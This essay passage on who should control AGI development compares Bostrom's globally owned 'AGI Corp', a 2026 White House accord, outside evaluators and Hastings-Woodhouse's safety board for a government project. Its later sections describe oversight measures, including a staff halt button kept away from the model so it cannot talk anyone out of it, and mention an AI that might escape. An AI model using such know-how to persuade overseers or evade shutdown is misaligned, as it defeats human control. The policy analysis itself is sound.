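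In 1688 James II fled from an invading Dutch army, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The king could no longer tax without Parliament's consent or suspend its laws, and the Crown later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. William needed Parliament's money for his wars, and Parliament represented many of the wealthy people who lent to him. Parliament's side had also removed two kings in forty years, so a king considering default had reason to fear losing his throne. North and Weingast thought the king's remaining powers and the independent courts kept Parliament from seizing property itself. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by 1739.

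The main historical objection is that private property was already safe before 1688. In 1996 the economic historian Gregory Clark studied returns on land and similar assets in England from 1540 onward and found no sign that the revolution had affected them. Owners seem to have trusted their property rights since at least 1600, even through a civil war. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government kept paying high interest for decades after the revolution, and that wars were a major reason. The new constitution probably made the Crown a better borrower eventually, but it may have done little for people who owned a farm or a workshop.

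The Crown also expected to borrow again, so its creditors could punish a default by refusing the next loan. A government that thought AGI would settle its conflicts for good might not care what investors would do next time.

### Bostrom's company

In 2014 Bostrom warned that a promising AI project could be nationalized. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes an approach that might make that less likely. Private companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments all over the world would own shares in them. He calls the model close to the status quo, and says he offers it for comparison with other plans, not because he is very confident in it.

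In his most detailed example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells several classes of shares. All earn profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might get Class C. Even rival governments could invest, up to perhaps 20% for any one country.

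The numbers of votes are only illustrations, but they show how far profit and control can be separated. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, the Class C owners would get 1% of the profits and about 85% of the votes. A foreign pension fund could make a lot of money from such a company without having any say in what it trained.

The US government could still block dangerous products, vet staff and even halt the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom suggests ways to make these promises harder to break. The government could write them into laws and treaties. The company could put intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries, and keep some of its data centers and weights abroad.

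He also describes a technical device. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the American data centers, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. If there were nine countries and the data centers needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by withholding their messages.

Bostrom puts much of his hope in the shareholders. Politicians and rich people who owned part of AGI Corp would lose money if the government seized it, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. North and Weingast thought something similar had happened in England, where people with money at stake were represented in Parliament.

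One commenter on the paper objected that the plan would legitimize a vast windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate retroactively from people who had followed the rules, but that governments could still tax them, perhaps with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. He ruled out tax rates close to 100% as confiscation. Between those two levels, a government could take much more from the owners and still keep its promise not to nationalize.

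### Would foreign owners stop a seizure?

Foreign ownership has not protected companies well from governments in past emergencies. During the First World War, the American government seized Bayer's New York subsidiary because Germans owned it, then sold it to an American company. In 2025, a Dutch minister took power over Nexperia's decisions even though a Chinese company, Wingtech, owned it. China's leverage in that dispute came from the Nexperia factory on its territory rather than from Wingtech's shares.

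Data centers abroad would therefore probably protect AGI Corp better than foreign shareholders would. But they could also frighten the government into acting. A general who learned that six foreign countries could together switch off America's best AI might want to seize it for that reason alone.

In the earlier seizure example, the patient state that expected to ruin the laboratory and paid full compensation had to value control at more than 81% of a year's output. If retaliation by foreign owners cost the state another 50% every year, that threshold would rise to 131%. This would deter a state that only wanted revenue, but not one that expected to lose a war without AGI.

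Bostrom acknowledges that his model might not survive every crisis, because no legal framework can withstand extraordinary enough political pressure. He thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than weapons makers, because they would have enormous profits and few employees, and the public might blame them for lost jobs.

He argues that the realistic alternatives are weaker. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue after the war unless both sides chose to stop. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, but it cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment that way. The amendment's right to compensation also covers foreign shareholders.

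One of his examples shows how slow that protection can be. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the army seized the land in 1876 and 1877. The Supreme Court did not rule until 1980 that the Sioux were owed compensation, of about $100 million.

Bostrom has a better answer to the problem of emergencies. He argues that the government would have less reason to seize a company it could already stop. If AI advanced too fast for ordinary regulation, he would accept officials working inside the company, a permanent oversight board or even a public-private partnership. These arrangements might well satisfy a frightened government and protect the shareholders' money, but the researchers would lose much of their independence.

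### The accord of September 29

The promises the American government and AI companies made in 2026 were much weaker than anything Bostrom proposed. On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign.

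The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. It also agreed to set up an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and have the reports sent to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a testing method.

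Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. All four commitments are promises by the companies, so a laboratory that keeps them gets no assurance that the government will leave it alone. Trump has separately ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, but he would lose little by changing his mind. His Commerce Department had also already blocked two models in June without any new law.

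On October 4 he announced a task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI work and deal with the companies. Its members also include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum justifying the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. El Cronista found no sign that the task force would enforce the accord. Clayton said the task force would consider what Congress could do, and cited finance, where regulators had worked out risk models with the banks.

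The two sides have at least set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditors found anything.

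The terms of the government's own access to new models are even less public. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework for voluntary government reviews before officials briefed them on it. The White House would not say whether it would ever publish the document. If the framework limits what officials may ask for, a company that was not briefed could not hold them to those limits.

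### Does letting outsiders in prevent a takeover?

Also in September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let evaluators from outside organizations work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would not be government officials, but they could give officials a reason to trust the laboratories. They could also tell officials when to intervene.

A simple example shows when each effect is likely to dominate. Suppose that seizing a laboratory does a government 10 units of harm, and leaving a dangerous project alone does it 100. If officials think there is a 30% chance that the project is dangerous and cannot inspect the laboratory, they expect 30 units of harm from waiting, which is more than 10, so they seize it. If reliable evaluators can tell them whether the project is dangerous, they seize the laboratory only when it is, and the chance of a takeover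 falls from 100% to 30%.

Suppose officials think the chance of danger is only 5%. Without evaluators, they expect to lose 5 by waiting, so they leave the laboratory alone. With evaluators, the chance of a takeover rises from zero to 5%. Access therefore makes a takeover less likely when the government is already frightened, but more likely when it was not paying much attention. The American government was paying a lot of attention by late 2026, so the laboratories' offers look sensible even from a selfish point of view.

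Anthropic experienced both effects in June. Amazon's report to officials led to the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's promise to work with officials on security helped end them.

The example leaves out what a government learns about running a laboratory. If officials can learn from evaluators which methods work and which employees matter, a takeover would damage the research less and look more attractive. A company can limit this by defining what evaluators may see and pass on, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's published report. These limits also make it harder for the public to judge whether the evaluators are right to be satisfied.

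### Safeguards inside a government project

If the US government takes over anyway, Congress could limit what the people running the project may do. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development.

Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to stop the project. The staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, before using it internally and before giving it more access to other systems. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two could block the next step.

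Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by asking a designated colleague to stop it. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not talk them out of it. The person who asked might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's own risk monitors, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

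Another group would track China's progress and work separately from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate the threat in order to go faster. It would also plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power. The response might be to shut the project down or call in the military.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project could pause without worrying about less careful American competitors. She also admits that nobody yet knows how to prove a much more capable model is safe, so following her rules would probably delay AGI. A president who had created the project to beat China would be tempted to overrule a board that kept saying no.

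It isn't clear that the board could resist. One of her models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms, but Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. She would also limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave the wider danger of concentrated power to others. The board could therefore stop an AI that might escape, but would have no say over a government that used a perfectly obedient AI against its opponents.

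### Unchecked companies and unchecked governments

The best argument against leaving companies unchecked is that they can impose far more risk than they could pay for. If a training run has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can lose no more than that, so its shareholders' expected loss is $14 billion, and the run is worthwhile for them if they expect it to earn more. Competition can push the owners to go ahead even though they would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead.

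The best argument against an unchecked government is that no higher authority can restrain it the way police and courts can restrain a company. Dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who might refuse to cooperate. The English Crown kept its promises largely because it needed other people's money. A government with AGI might not need people's money or cooperation. Bostrom adds that democratic control can fail long before that point. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, though vice president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died.

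Public ownership also doesn't give everyone at risk a say. Bostrom calculates that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares it with share ownership around the world using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for the national project, even if every American had an equal stake, and is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. But AGI Corp could be more unequal than the stock market as a whole, especially if its founders kept most of the votes.

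The danger from companies is a good reason to give the government a veto over what they train, but a weaker reason to let it take them over, because a government racing a rival would also risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Bostrom favors what he calls a dual veto, in which a project goes ahead only if both the company and the government want it to. He says a government project has only one veto. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would add a second, but a president might be able to remove its members.

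A dual veto would work badly if the company and the government stopped being independent. In the version of Bostrom's plan with a single AGI company, officials might suppress its competitors, buy its shares and sit in on its decisions. Its executives and the president could then want the same thing, and neither would have much reason to use a veto.
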